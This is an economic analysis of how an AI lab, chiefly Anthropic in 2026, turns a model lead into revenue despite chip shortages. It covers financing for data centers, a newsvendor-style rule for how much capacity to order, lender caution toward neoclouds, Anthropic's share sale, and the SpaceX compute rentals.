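Anthropic's revenue grew more than fivefold in five months. The company got more chips during this time, and in May it agreed to rent a whole data center from SpaceX's AI division, but additional compute explains only part of the growth. From the first quarter to the second, spending on compute rose by about 64%, while revenue rose by 144%.

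The rest came from earning more with each chip. Anthropic gets 79% of its revenue from customers who pay by usage and 21% from subscriptions. A subscriber who hits a usage cap still pays the same flat fee, and the chips this frees can serve a company that pays per token. Caps on subscribers may therefore have increased Anthropic's revenue in the short run. Revenue can be misleading here because it doesn't reflect the work that capped subscribers didn't get done.

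Tech Brew reported in April that frequent downtime was pushing some of Anthropic's business customers to competitors. The spending Anthropic lost was tiny compared with the growth in spending by customers who stayed. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at roughly 900%, which means that the customers it had a year earlier, including those who have since left, now spend nine times as much in total. Many customers could still have left. If they had accounted for half the spending, the rest would have had to increase theirs eighteenfold, which is possible with a few very large buyers. Anthropic's five largest customers account for about a quarter of its revenue.

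Many companies also use both Claude and OpenAI's models, and move work between them as new versions come out. A company that hits one of Anthropic's caps can send its extra work to OpenAI and return the next morning. Anthropic may therefore have lost a lot of work because of the caps, but few customers.

Thompson had predicted roughly this outcome. He thought "owning demand" would matter more than owning supply, because the company with the most attractive product earns the money to buy compute from others, even at high prices. Amodei had made a similar bet when he said he would rather lose some customers for a while than risk bankruptcy by buying too many chips. Revenue in the first half of 2026 supports them both, but it can't show how much Anthropic would have sold with twice the chips, which could have been far more.

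Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic had returned to losing money. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the previous quarter, compared with a rise of $6.8 billion in the second quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that the extra compute turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Compute was not the only cause, because Anthropic also recorded about $2 billion in charges for matching charitable donations, more than three times the loss.

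Anthropic's growth slowed after it bought more chips, which suggests that a lack of chips wasn't the main thing holding it back. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown mostly to the models. Users disliked several versions of Opus, Fable had problems with how it stored customers' data, and OpenAI's new model, Astra, was impressive. Business may also be slower in summer. Price cuts explain a little of the slowdown. Anthropic estimated that they lowered revenue by about $600 million, and without them growth would have been 52% instead of 47%.

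Anthropic grew fastest when it had a clear lead and too few chips, and more slowly when it had more chips and a smaller lead. This evidence covers one company over nine months, and very fast growth tends to slow anyway. Still, it is the best evidence so far that a leader can turn its lead into revenue despite a shortage of serving capacity, at least when it can choose which customers to serve.

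## Financing new capacity before the lead runs out

The leads measured in late 2026 last about three to eight months, while a new data center takes one to two years to build and fill. A lab that orders more capacity because customers want its current model will therefore usually get the chips after a rival has matched that model.

Anthropic's expansion gives a rough idea of how long financing new capacity takes. In November 2025 it announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. The first racks were arriving by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Lenders release the money for the chips in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and about 70% of it should be released by the summer of 2027, some 20 months after the announcement. Anthropic had a head start because it worked with several developers that already controlled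 sites with power connections and permits.

Suppose Lab A orders 2 gigawatts today, enough to double its compute, and receives them after 18 months. Lab B matches Lab A's current model in month 6, so the new chips arrive a year after B has caught up. They will serve a leading model only if Lab A has renewed its lead in months 6, 12 and 18. If A has an 80% chance of succeeding each time, the chance of all three is 51%. At 50% each time, it is about 13%. (A lab can also lose its lead and regain it, which would improve these odds.)

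If Lab A doubles its compute and Lab B doesn't, Lab A's average task has to be worth more than twice as much as Lab B's, instead of more than four times as much. But Lab B can order chips too, which would cancel the gain.

A lab can still use a lead to get new capacity if lenders take it as a sign that more leads will follow. They may then finance chips today based on revenue that the lab won't have for another year or two. The lab could use a six-month lead to finance chips that last five years, though it would be using them for later models.

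### How much to order

In Patel's February 2026 interview, Amodei explained why Anthropic did not buy as much compute as it could. Its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached $9–10 billion. Two more years at that rate would bring revenue to roughly $1 trillion. But if Anthropic committed to $1 trillion of compute in advance and then earned only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt.

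At that rate of growth, revenue passes $800 billion five weeks before it reaches $1 trillion, so the company would fail if its revenue arrived just five weeks later than forecast. Amodei's example is extreme, since a company that spends all its expected revenue on compute makes no profit even if the forecast is right. He also expected growth to slow somewhat in 2026. It hardly slowed, and his company ran short of chips because it had ordered cautiously.

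A shop that sells newspapers has a milder version of the same problem. It has to buy its papers in the morning, before it knows how many people will want one. Economists call the standard answer the newsvendor rule, and it works for compute as well. Let c be the yearly cost of one more megawatt and r what the megawatt earns if customers need it. The lab pays c in any case, so it should keep ordering until

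$$P(\text{demand} > \text{capacity}) \times r = c$$

which means that the chance of having enough should equal

$$\frac{r - c}{r}$$

If a megawatt can earn $50 million and costs $13 million, the lab should buy enough capacity to have a 74% chance of meeting demand, which is the $37 million left after cost divided by the $50 million earned. It should expect to run short about one time in four, because always having enough would mean paying for many chips it rarely uses.

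This version of the rule gives an unneeded megawatt no value, but the lab could use it for research or rent it out. If that is worth $8 million a year, the target rises to (50 − 13)/(50 − 8), or 88%. If an unneeded megawatt is worth nothing, but Lab B has caught up by the time the chips arrive and Lab A has to cut its prices until a megawatt earns only $25 million, the target falls to (25 − 13)/25, or 48%.

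The rule also maximizes average profit, which is the wrong aim for a company that one bad year could destroy. Suppose Lab A thinks that in 18 months its customers will need 1 gigawatt of serving capacity (a 25% chance), 2 gigawatts (30%), 4 gigawatts (25%) or 8 gigawatts (20%). The lab spends $30 billion a year on research and staff and has $20 billion in the bank.

| Serving capacity | Average yearly profit | Profit if demand is only 1 GW | Chance of running out of cash |
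|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | $7 billion | $7 billion | 0% |
| 2 GW | $31.5 billion | −$6 billion | 0% |
| 4 GW | $50.5 billion | −$32 billion | 25% |
| 8 GW | $38.5 billion | −$84 billion | 55% |

Lab A should have 4 gigawatts under the newsvendor rule, because 2 would be enough only 55% of the time. But that much capacity carries a 25% chance of bankruptcy. The extra $19 billion of average profit is worth that risk only if the rest of the company's future is worth less than $76 billion. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in November 2026 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). At that value, even a 2% chance of bankruptcy would mean an expected loss of $30 billion, which is more than the extra profit.

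Lab A should therefore have 2 gigawatts, and it will be short of chips 45% of the time. It could safely have 4 gigawatts if it first raised another $20 billion from shareholders, who don't have to be repaid in a bad year.

Lab A could survive a bad year by renting out its spare chips if its customers have gone to Lab B, because Lab B will then need more chips and will probably pay well for them. But if customers want less AI than everyone expected, all the labs will have spare chips at once and rents will collapse. Lab A could use its spare chips for research instead, but that would bring in no cash that year. The 88% target is therefore a poor guide for a lab without savings.

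According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile so that it can pay its bills even if demand disappoints. That percentile concerns whether revenue will cover the bills, while the 74% concerns whether the chips will cover demand, so the lower figure doesn't by itself show more caution. Because a megawatt can earn nearly four times what it costs, revenue in a bad year can pay for more capacity than customers need that year. For example, Lab A chooses 2 gigawatts despite a 25% chance of needing only one.

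### Borrowing with a supplier's support

Lab A doesn't have to pay for the chips up front. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced its $50 billion plan. By August 2026, Epoch AI could trace nearly $50 billion of debt that other companies had raised to carry out the plan, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

The largest part was $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of the TPUs that Broadcom makes for Google. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, along with Blackstone and several banks. They lend to a company that exists only to buy the racks and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans with interest. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. If the sale raises too little, Broadcom makes up the difference for most of the lenders, up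 to a reported $29 billion.

| Class of lender | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

The B lenders charge 2.75 points more than the A2 lenders because they have no support from Broadcom and are repaid only after the other two classes. Broadcom's support alone is therefore worth less than 2.75 points.

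Even the full difference is small for a lab with plenty of customers. The chips cost at most $34.5 million per megawatt, so another 2.75 points of interest adds less than $1 million a year to the cost of a megawatt that might earn $50 million. Broadcom's support probably matters more for how much Anthropic could borrow than for the interest rate. Investors lent only $4.5 billion without that support, and nobody knows whether they would have lent the other $30 billion at 8.5%.

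The chips also need buildings. At five sites, developers set up separate companies that borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data centers. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and supply the space to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google will cover part of the loss.

At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the developer TeraWulf has promised to finish the buildings, and Fluidstack starts paying rent on each one when it receives it, under a ten-year lease. Google got rights to acquire TeraWulf shares in return for its support. Lenders still charge 7.75% interest on the $3.2 billion borrowed for the site, which Epoch AI attributes partly to the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

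Broadcom and Google take these risks because they sell more chips when Anthropic expands. Capacity's *What is circular financing in AI infrastructure* (2026) describes a general pattern in which a supplier invests in or lends to a customer, which then commits to years of purchases from it. Broadcom's guarantee is similar, except that other investors provide the cash. The guarantee would be weakest if Anthropic failed, which is when the lenders would need it most. Broadcom would owe up to $29 billion just after losing one of its biggest AI customers, and the racks might be hard to sell because other labs could be in trouble too.

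Broadcom also extends credit to Anthropic directly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, or written promises to pay, in place of rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while it is in breach of the agreement, and the interest compounds quarterly. At 9%, a note left unpaid for five years would grow by 56%. The notes help Anthropic through a year when its revenue arrives late, but if the revenue never arrives, the company will owe more than if it had paid the rent in cash. Google can also make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets.

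A lab can also reduce its risk by securing data center space early and buying chips later, when it knows more about its needs. Anthropic does this under an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). At the five sites in Epoch AI's study, the buildings cost about $10.6 million per megawatt, less than a third as much as the chips.

Suppose that $3 million of the $13 million yearly cost is for the building and $10 million is for chips. When demand turns up, the reserved space lets the lab earn $50 million for another $10 million, so the space is worth $40 million. When demand doesn't turn up, the lab loses only $3 million. The newsvendor rule then gives

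$$\frac{40 - 3}{40} \approx 93\%$$

for the space, compared with 74% when the lab has to buy everything at once. Lab A could reserve enough space for nearly any level of demand, and much of its risk of bankruptcy would disappear. But this works only if it can get chips quickly when it wants them, which is doubtful when every lab wants them at the same time.

Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to limit the growth of frontier compute in the near term. It argued that lenders willing to support a company with $9 billion of revenue should be willing to lend far more to one with $47 billion. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone described the first $35 billion as the start of a program for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. But at the same price per gigawatt, the chips for that program would cost about $690 billion. One successful deal a twentieth of that size is weak evidence that lenders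 will provide the full amount. Forkast did describe a preliminary $36 billion follow-on deal with the same structure.

### Lenders in the autumn of 2026

Lenders became less willing to finance data centers during 2026. In December 2025, so many lenders wanted to finance them that one borrower sought a loan for 150% of the construction cost (Bloomberg, *AI Data Center Boom Sparks Fears of Glut Amid Lending Frenzy*, 2025). Ten months later, Hoffman's *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips* (2026) described growing "fear and exasperation" among the lenders behind the boom. The yield on the safest data center bonds rose from below 5% to nearly 7% during 2026, according to Blakeley's *The AI boom is running out of credit* (2026). Bank analysts think such bonds become much harder to sell as yields approach 8%.

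The neoclouds, newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, had the most trouble. On October 14 the shares of CoreWeave, one of the largest, fell by more than 15%. Some of its bonds sold for less than 80 cents on the dollar, yielding over 15%, and the price of insurance against a default implied that one was more likely than not within five years. These figures come from 龙's article *市场终于发现，AI最大的瓶颈不是电，不是芯片，而是钱* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. CoreWeave had $104 billion of undelivered orders, and its immediate problem was getting the money to build what customers had ordered.

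Interest matters much more to a neocloud than to a lab. A megawatt of chips and buildings costs about $45 million at the prices in Epoch AI's study. Borrowing that at 15% instead of 5.75% adds about $4 million a year. A lab that earns $50 million from the megawatt can absorb this, but a neocloud that rents it out for around $13 million probably can't, because it has to pay for the chips and electricity out of that.

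CoreWeave executive Nick Robbins told The Information that capital markets would always finance construction for customers with investment-grade credit. He has an interest in saying so, but the 15% yield doesn't prove him wrong, because the bonds are unsecured and give buyers no claim on any particular data center or contract. A loan against one building with a reliable tenant is much safer.

The evidence on total lending is mixed. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Yet a Goldman Sachs trader quoted by 龙 blamed a rise in long-term interest rates on the huge amount of debt that large cloud and chip companies sold in September. The two accounts presumably count different borrowers, in which case the largest companies could still borrow while smaller ones were having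 trouble.

Even the largest companies will need to borrow heavily. Goldman expects the biggest cloud companies to make $1.2 trillion of capital investments in 2027, more than the $1.1 trillion of cash it expects their businesses to generate. It thinks they will have to borrow at least 35% of the money for those investments, or over $400 billion.

Several people in the industry now call money the main constraint. The view of Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, is the most telling because his company's credit backs Anthropic's chips. Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centers, and predicted that many neoclouds would fail. But Musk's SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic, so it would benefit if its smaller competitors failed.

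Others think the main constraint is electricity. The Next Web's *AI's power crunch is sending data-centre builders to the banks* makes this case, but it also shows that a power shortage increases how much money builders have to raise. They need billions of dollars in financing commitments to secure a power supply, often before they have any tenants.

### Which projects Nvidia supports

Nvidia has filled part of the financing gap for smaller cloud companies. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares it to a central bank for companies that buy its chips. Nearly all of the $170 billion is guarantees and other commitments, such as promises to buy capacity or to pay landlords if a tenant defaults, according to Parekh's *Nvidia’s $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (2026). Nvidia also has about $7 billion invested or promised in AI cloud companies,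 and its investments help pay for the part of a project that lenders won't finance.

This support comes with conditions. Nvidia agreed in August to guarantee $105 billion for an OpenAI campus in Ohio, and OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia's equipment there. In November Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the guarantee would apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment were under way (Technopolis News, *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*, 2026). Such a guarantee can make a sound project cheaper, but it can't help a project that has no lenders.

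Nvidia was also in talks to guarantee billions of dollars of debt for Nscale, a young cloud company that plans a 460-megawatt data center for Anthropic. The deal was unsigned when The Information described it in *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider’s $45 Billion Anthropic Project*. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’* that Anthropic can withdraw if Nscale misses its fundraising deadline. Both projects have a leading lab as the customer, and a neocloud without one would probably find it harder to get Nvidia's support.

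### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's amended prospectus shows how much it depends on such companies. Anthropic reported $895.4 billion of commitments on November 2, almost all for compute, and raised the figure to $900.9 billion on November 10. Of the earlier total, $213.8 billion is for arrangements that are still cancellable or that depend on conditions, such as the supplier obtaining financing, buildings or regulatory approval. Nscale, for example, has promised only to use its best efforts to raise money. Cape Fear Advisors noted that another $34.9 billion will lapse if Lambda, also a neocloud, fails to secure the lease on its building.

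The conditions protect Anthropic from paying for a data center that nobody builds, but they also mean that almost a quarter of its planned spending is for capacity that may never arrive. Little of this capacity is due soon. Of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic expected to pay in the year to September 2027, only $4.3 billion was conditional or open to cancellation. If lenders stay cautious, most of the effect on Anthropic will come after that date, when its rivals will probably have matched everything it sells today.

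The firm commitments carry the risk that Amodei described in February. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon $110 billion, with some exceptions, whether or not it uses the capacity. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers have made no similar promise.

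Anthropic's compute commitments are a large bet, but a much safer one than the bet in Amodei's example, which needed revenue to grow tenfold every year. According to updated figures in EconoTimes, Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030, which averages about $117 billion a year after the first year. Its annualized revenue in October was $80 billion. Revenue would have to grow by almost half to cover the later compute bills, and by more to cover everything else, including another $150–175 billion of payments that Anthropic expects but leaves out of the total.

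### The November share sale

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on November 19, about a month after CoreWeave's shares fell. It had expected a price of $70 to $78 in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days earlier. The public bought $93.5 billion of shares, including some from existing shareholders (Anthropic, 2026). AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion at the same price.

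These seven companies make chips or run clouds, and some of their $26 billion will come back to them as orders, so their purchase is weak evidence of what independent investors think. But the public bought more than three times as much, at a price above the expected range. The $1.5 trillion valuation was still below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), so investors showed some restraint.

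Anthropic itself received about $117.6 billion before fees, on top of the $131 billion it already had by Mowshowitz's count from the October prospectus. The total of about $249 billion is three and a half times the $70.7 billion of compute bills due in the first year. Money that shareholders have already paid can't disappear when interest rates rise. It also protects Anthropic against a bad year, as the extra $20 billion did for Lab A, so Anthropic can now afford to commit to more compute. If Nscale can't find lenders, Anthropic could pay for some of the data center.

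These events support Epoch AI's conclusion that financing is unlikely to stop Anthropic from getting the capacity it expects over the next year. They don't justify extending that conclusion to the whole industry, because by October 2026 investors had become much more selective. OpenAI cut the valuation it was seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion, and CoreWeave's bonds were trading as if the company would probably default. Neoclouds may still limit Anthropic's growth after September 2027, when most of the conditional contracts are due.

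Selective investors help a lab that seems likely to stay ahead, because its rivals can't match its orders. Suppose that investors expect Lab A to keep renewing its lead and give it the money for 4 gigawatts, while Lab B can finance only one. After 18 months Lab A has 6 gigawatts and Lab B has 5. With 40% of each for serving, and Lab A's models still needing twice the compute per task, Lab A's average task has to be worth more than

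$$\frac{2.0}{2.4} \times \frac{2}{1} \approx 1.7$$

times as much as Lab B's, instead of four times. Lab A gets there without any help from the model it has today, which Lab B matched a year earlier. It does depend on investors being right that Lab A will stay ahead. It also depends on Lab B needing their money, which would be less true of a company like Google that can pay for many of its chips out of its other businesses.

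## Outbidding rivals for capacity that already exists

A lab that can't wait 18 months for a new data center can try to rent an existing one. In May 2026, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis owned by SpaceX, which develops a competing model, Grok. Anthropic expected to have the chips within the month.

Renting chips is the fastest way to turn a lead into deployment. If the best model earns more per chip, its owner can pay more for chips than anyone else, serve more customers, and use the revenue to rent more chips.

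### Revenue per megawatt

Industry analyst Dylan Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that a megawatt of compute costs $10–15 million a year and that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million from each megawatt used to serve customers. These are estimates, and in the same conversation he also mentioned revenue of $30–40 million and more than $60 million. But $50 million is plausible. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion in July. If it had 3.5 gigawatts by then and used 40% of that for serving, each serving megawatt earned about $46 million a year.

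Let r be what a megawatt earns in a year and c what it costs to rent. The surplus from one megawatt can then pay for another

$$\frac{r - c}{c}$$

megawatts. With r at $50 million, the result depends heavily on the rent:

| Yearly rent per megawatt | Surplus | Extra megawatts the surplus can rent |
|---|---|---|
| $13 million | $37 million | 2.8 |
| $25 million | $25 million | 1.0 |
| $40 million | $10 million | 0.25 |
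| $50 million | none | 0 |

At a rent of $13 million per megawatt, a lab that spent its whole surplus on serving capacity could nearly quadruple that capacity in a year, as long as it kept finding customers who paid as much. Labs grow more slowly because they use most of their chips for research. If 40% of each new megawatt serves customers, the megawatt brings in $20 million, and the surplus after rent pays for only about half a megawatt more. At a rent of $25 million, the lab loses money unless the research earns enough later to cover the loss.

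A better model doesn't always earn more per megawatt. Revenue per megawatt depends on the price of a task divided by the compute it takes. Lab A's model needs twice the compute per task, so Lab A can outbid Lab B only if its tasks sell for more than twice as much. Lab A delivers more total value than Lab B only if its tasks are worth more than four times as much. Renting matters most when Lab A's tasks are worth two to four times as much as Lab B's, because Lab A then delivers less total value but can afford to outbid Lab B.

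### The SpaceX rentals

SpaceX could rent out Colossus 1, a finished data center, because it was training its next model, Grok 5, at a second site, Colossus 2, according to its prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* gives the size of Colossus 1 as more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips. On the day it announced the deal, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code for paying subscribers and stopped lowering them at peak hours for Pro and Max accounts. It credited both the SpaceX deal and its other recent compute deals for these changes.

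The price became public on May 20, when SpaceX filed to sell shares. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June, and that either side could leave on 90 days' notice. The deal also covered part of Colossus 2. Musk then said SpaceX had committed to only 180 days of the three-year term, after which either side could give 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He added that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term.

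Google signed a similar deal two weeks later. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reported that Google would pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 and could cancel if SpaceX did not deliver the chips by September 30. Google called this "bridge capacity" for its business AI product, Gemini Enterprise, according to The Next Web. Google needed the extra capacity even though, by Epoch AI's estimate, it owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

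Anthropic kept adding to its order until October. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the latest terms, which come from Anthropic's prospectus.

| | Anthropic, May 2026 | Google, June 2026 | Anthropic, all deals by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | about 110,000 Nvidia chips | perhaps 0.9–1.5 GW |
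| Monthly payment | $1.25 billion | $920 million, from October | about $3.1 billion, from December |
| Runs until | May 2029 | June 2029 | 2029 |
| Total | nearly $45 billion | about $30 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| Exit | 90 days' notice | if chips were late | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

The capacity in the last column is an estimate that assumes Anthropic pays $25–40 million a year per megawatt, the range Dylan Patel gave for SpaceX's prices. The total is a maximum because Anthropic can leave the agreements long before 2029. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that it could leave one by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May.

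The price Google is paying works out to about $11 per chip-hour. Patel puts the ordinary price at $10–15 million per megawatt, or about $2.30–3.40 per chip-hour at 2 kilowatts per chip. Google is therefore paying at least three times the usual rate, partly to get a large number of chips within four months.

The rentals quickly changed SpaceX's business. Its AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter and passed that of its Starlink satellite service, as Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported. In September its finance chief, Bret Johnson, put compute rentals at $41.1 billion a year after another contract, worth $1.11 billion a month, with an unnamed customer. (ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI заполучила загадочного заказчика, который будет приносить ей $13,3 млрд в год* (2026) has the details.)

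Anthropic's results were less impressive. Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the customer that provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or $5.0 billion. Cape Fear Advisors noted that Anthropic spent the same amount on short-term compute that quarter. If the two figures are for the same chips, Anthropic spent half its compute budget renting roughly 500–800 megawatts.

The revenue from the next megawatt matters more to a bidder than the average revenue per megawatt. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose by about $3.10 for each extra dollar it spent on compute. Between the second and third quarters, when the SpaceX bills arrived in full, it rose by about $1.25. The drop had other causes too, but the extra revenue left little after paying for the extra compute. The loop was therefore much weaker than Patel's average of $50 million suggests.

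### How much of the world's compute two labs could take

Dylan Patel thinks the loop will continue for years. He estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about 30% of the compute added worldwide in 2026 and will take 40–50% in 2027, reaching half by the end of that year.

Half of new compute is a much smaller share of the total. Epoch AI estimated that the two labs used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Even with xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the AI labs inside Google and Meta included, the share was probably under half. Epoch calls these figures tentative.

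OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If that was 10% of the world's total, the low end of Epoch's range, the total was 19 gigawatts. Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. The table assumes that the two labs take 30%, 45% and 75% of those additions.

| End of year | World | OpenAI and Anthropic | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 19 GW | 3.3 GW | 17% |
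| 2026 | 49 GW | 12 GW | 25% |
| 2027 | 99 GW | 35 GW | 35% |
| 2028 | 169 GW | 87 GW | 52% |

Newer chips do more work per watt, so the labs' share of computing power would be higher than their share of electricity. But the last row depends on a 75% share of new compute, which Patel himself called very aggressive. He thinks the labs would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt to get it.

The 2027 row also looks high. Epoch AI cites an internal OpenAI forecast of a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for that year. If OpenAI has 12, Anthropic would need 23 to match the row. 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, inferred from Broadcom's September earnings call that Anthropic wants 5 gigawatts from Broadcom in 2027 and 10 in 2028. Anthropic may have 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, so 5 more from Broadcom and up to 4 more from Amazon would bring it to 15. The two labs would then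 have 27% of the world's total at the end of 2027, rather than the row's 35%. But Patel may know of contracts that aren't public, and Anthropic has signed smaller deals with several other suppliers.

### Why money can't buy all the chips

Most compute is never open to bidding because customers reserve the chips before they are installed. A cloud company usually needs a customer's commitment before lenders will finance its data center. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June, Anthropic alone had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Because most compute is reserved in advance, Dylan Patel expects most of it to sell for less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027. Long contracts save the leader from paying SpaceX's prices for all its compute, but they also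 prevent it from buying the chips its rivals have reserved.

That leaves the few companies rich enough to build without a customer. Patel named SpaceX and Meta, which he said was hoarding compute. Musk seems to judge SpaceX's chips by their opportunity cost. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that he told staff that what each chip earns matters most, ahead of benchmark scores. *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026) suggests that renting to rivals may be SpaceX's best move by that measure. Musk was reluctant to rent to rivals at first, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*, but over the summer SpaceX was discussing a lease with Microsoft too.

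Meta may value its chips differently because it wants to catch up in AI. A company that hopes to have the best model in two years may turn down a high rent today. Musk also said of Colossus 1 that "we might need it back at some point". If Grok improves, SpaceX will have more reason to take back its chips just as Anthropic's lead is shrinking. Anthropic's larger suppliers also compete with it. As Forlini noted, Anthropic's prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs".

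Renting from a competitor gets Anthropic chips it can use now, but it also funds that competitor. Patel estimates that at $40 million per megawatt, SpaceX can recover the cost of its equipment in about a year. It can then build more capacity, which it could use to train a better Grok.

Chip and memory makers will also want a share of the money. Patel asked why Nvidia shouldn't raise its prices once it sees what SpaceX charges, and why memory makers such as SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung shouldn't follow. He expects memory prices to rise quickly and TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, to raise its prices slowly. If suppliers end up charging $50 million for a megawatt that earns $50 million, the leader can still get the chips and serve more customers, so it keeps its deployment advantage. But the loop stops because the leader has no surplus left to rent the next megawatt.

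How far prices rise depends on who else is bidding. Patel said anyone can rent a rack, download Kimi, and sell its output for more than the rack costs at ordinary prices, so the leader always has to outbid at least those buyers. If its only competitors are companies that serve open-weight models, it can pay slightly more than they can and keep the rest of its premium. But if a second lab has a model nearly as good, the two will bid prices up until most of the premium is gone. A lab that leads everyone except one rival may therefore earn plenty of revenue but get very little cheap compute.

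Open-weight models also limit what the leader can charge its own customers. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (June 2026) quoted Matt Rogers, chief executive of the start-up Mill, calling the risk of companies switching to cheaper models "existential". Anthropic's revenue kept growing after that, but more slowly. Its revenue per megawatt could also fall if it withholds its best model, because customers would then compare its second-best with whatever rivals are selling. Patel thought revenue could reach $70–80 million per megawatt by the end of 2027, but only if labs keep releasing their best models.

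### Lab A rents 0.6 gigawatts

Suppose Lab A finds an owner willing to rent it 0.6 gigawatts, gets the chips after three months, and uses all of them to serve customers. Its serving compute rises from 0.8 to 1.4 gigawatts, and its average task now has to be worth more than

$$\frac{1.6}{1.4} \times \frac{2}{1} \approx 2.3$$

times as much as Lab B's, instead of four times. Lab A has three months of its lead left.

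If A's tasks are worth three times as much as B's, A delivers 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 before the chips arrive, against B's 1.6, and 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 afterward. A averages 1.65 over the six months, barely ahead of B. It finishes the period ahead only if its tasks are worth more than about 2.9 times as much as B's.

Lab A also benefits from keeping the chips away from Lab B. If B had rented them instead, it would have had 2.2 gigawatts for serving, and A's tasks would have had to be worth 5.5 times as much as B's. A might therefore be willing to pay more than the chips will earn it, especially if B can't find other chips.

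But the lease may last longer than the lead. On terms like those Musk described, Lab A has to pay for 180 days plus 90 days' notice, or about nine months. Suppose a megawatt earns $50 million a year while A is ahead and $25 million a year after B catches up. If B catches up after three months, the rented chips bring in $7.5 billion before then and $7.5 billion over the next six months, for a total of $15 billion. At a rent of $25 million per megawatt per year, A pays about $11 billion and makes a profit. At $40 million, A pays $18 billion and loses $3 billion unless it renews its lead before the lease runs out.

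## Comparing serving capacity in the United States and China

The United States has better models than China and several times as many chips, unlike Lab A, which has a better model than its rival but half as many chips.

In April 2025 Lennart Heim argued that chips would matter more than model quality. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year, while the United States kept roughly ten times as much compute. He compared chips to production lines, since a company with only a few can make one excellent product but can't make many copies or try out many new designs. He also compared AI systems to remote employees who each need some computing power to work, so a country with ten times the compute can employ ten times as many.

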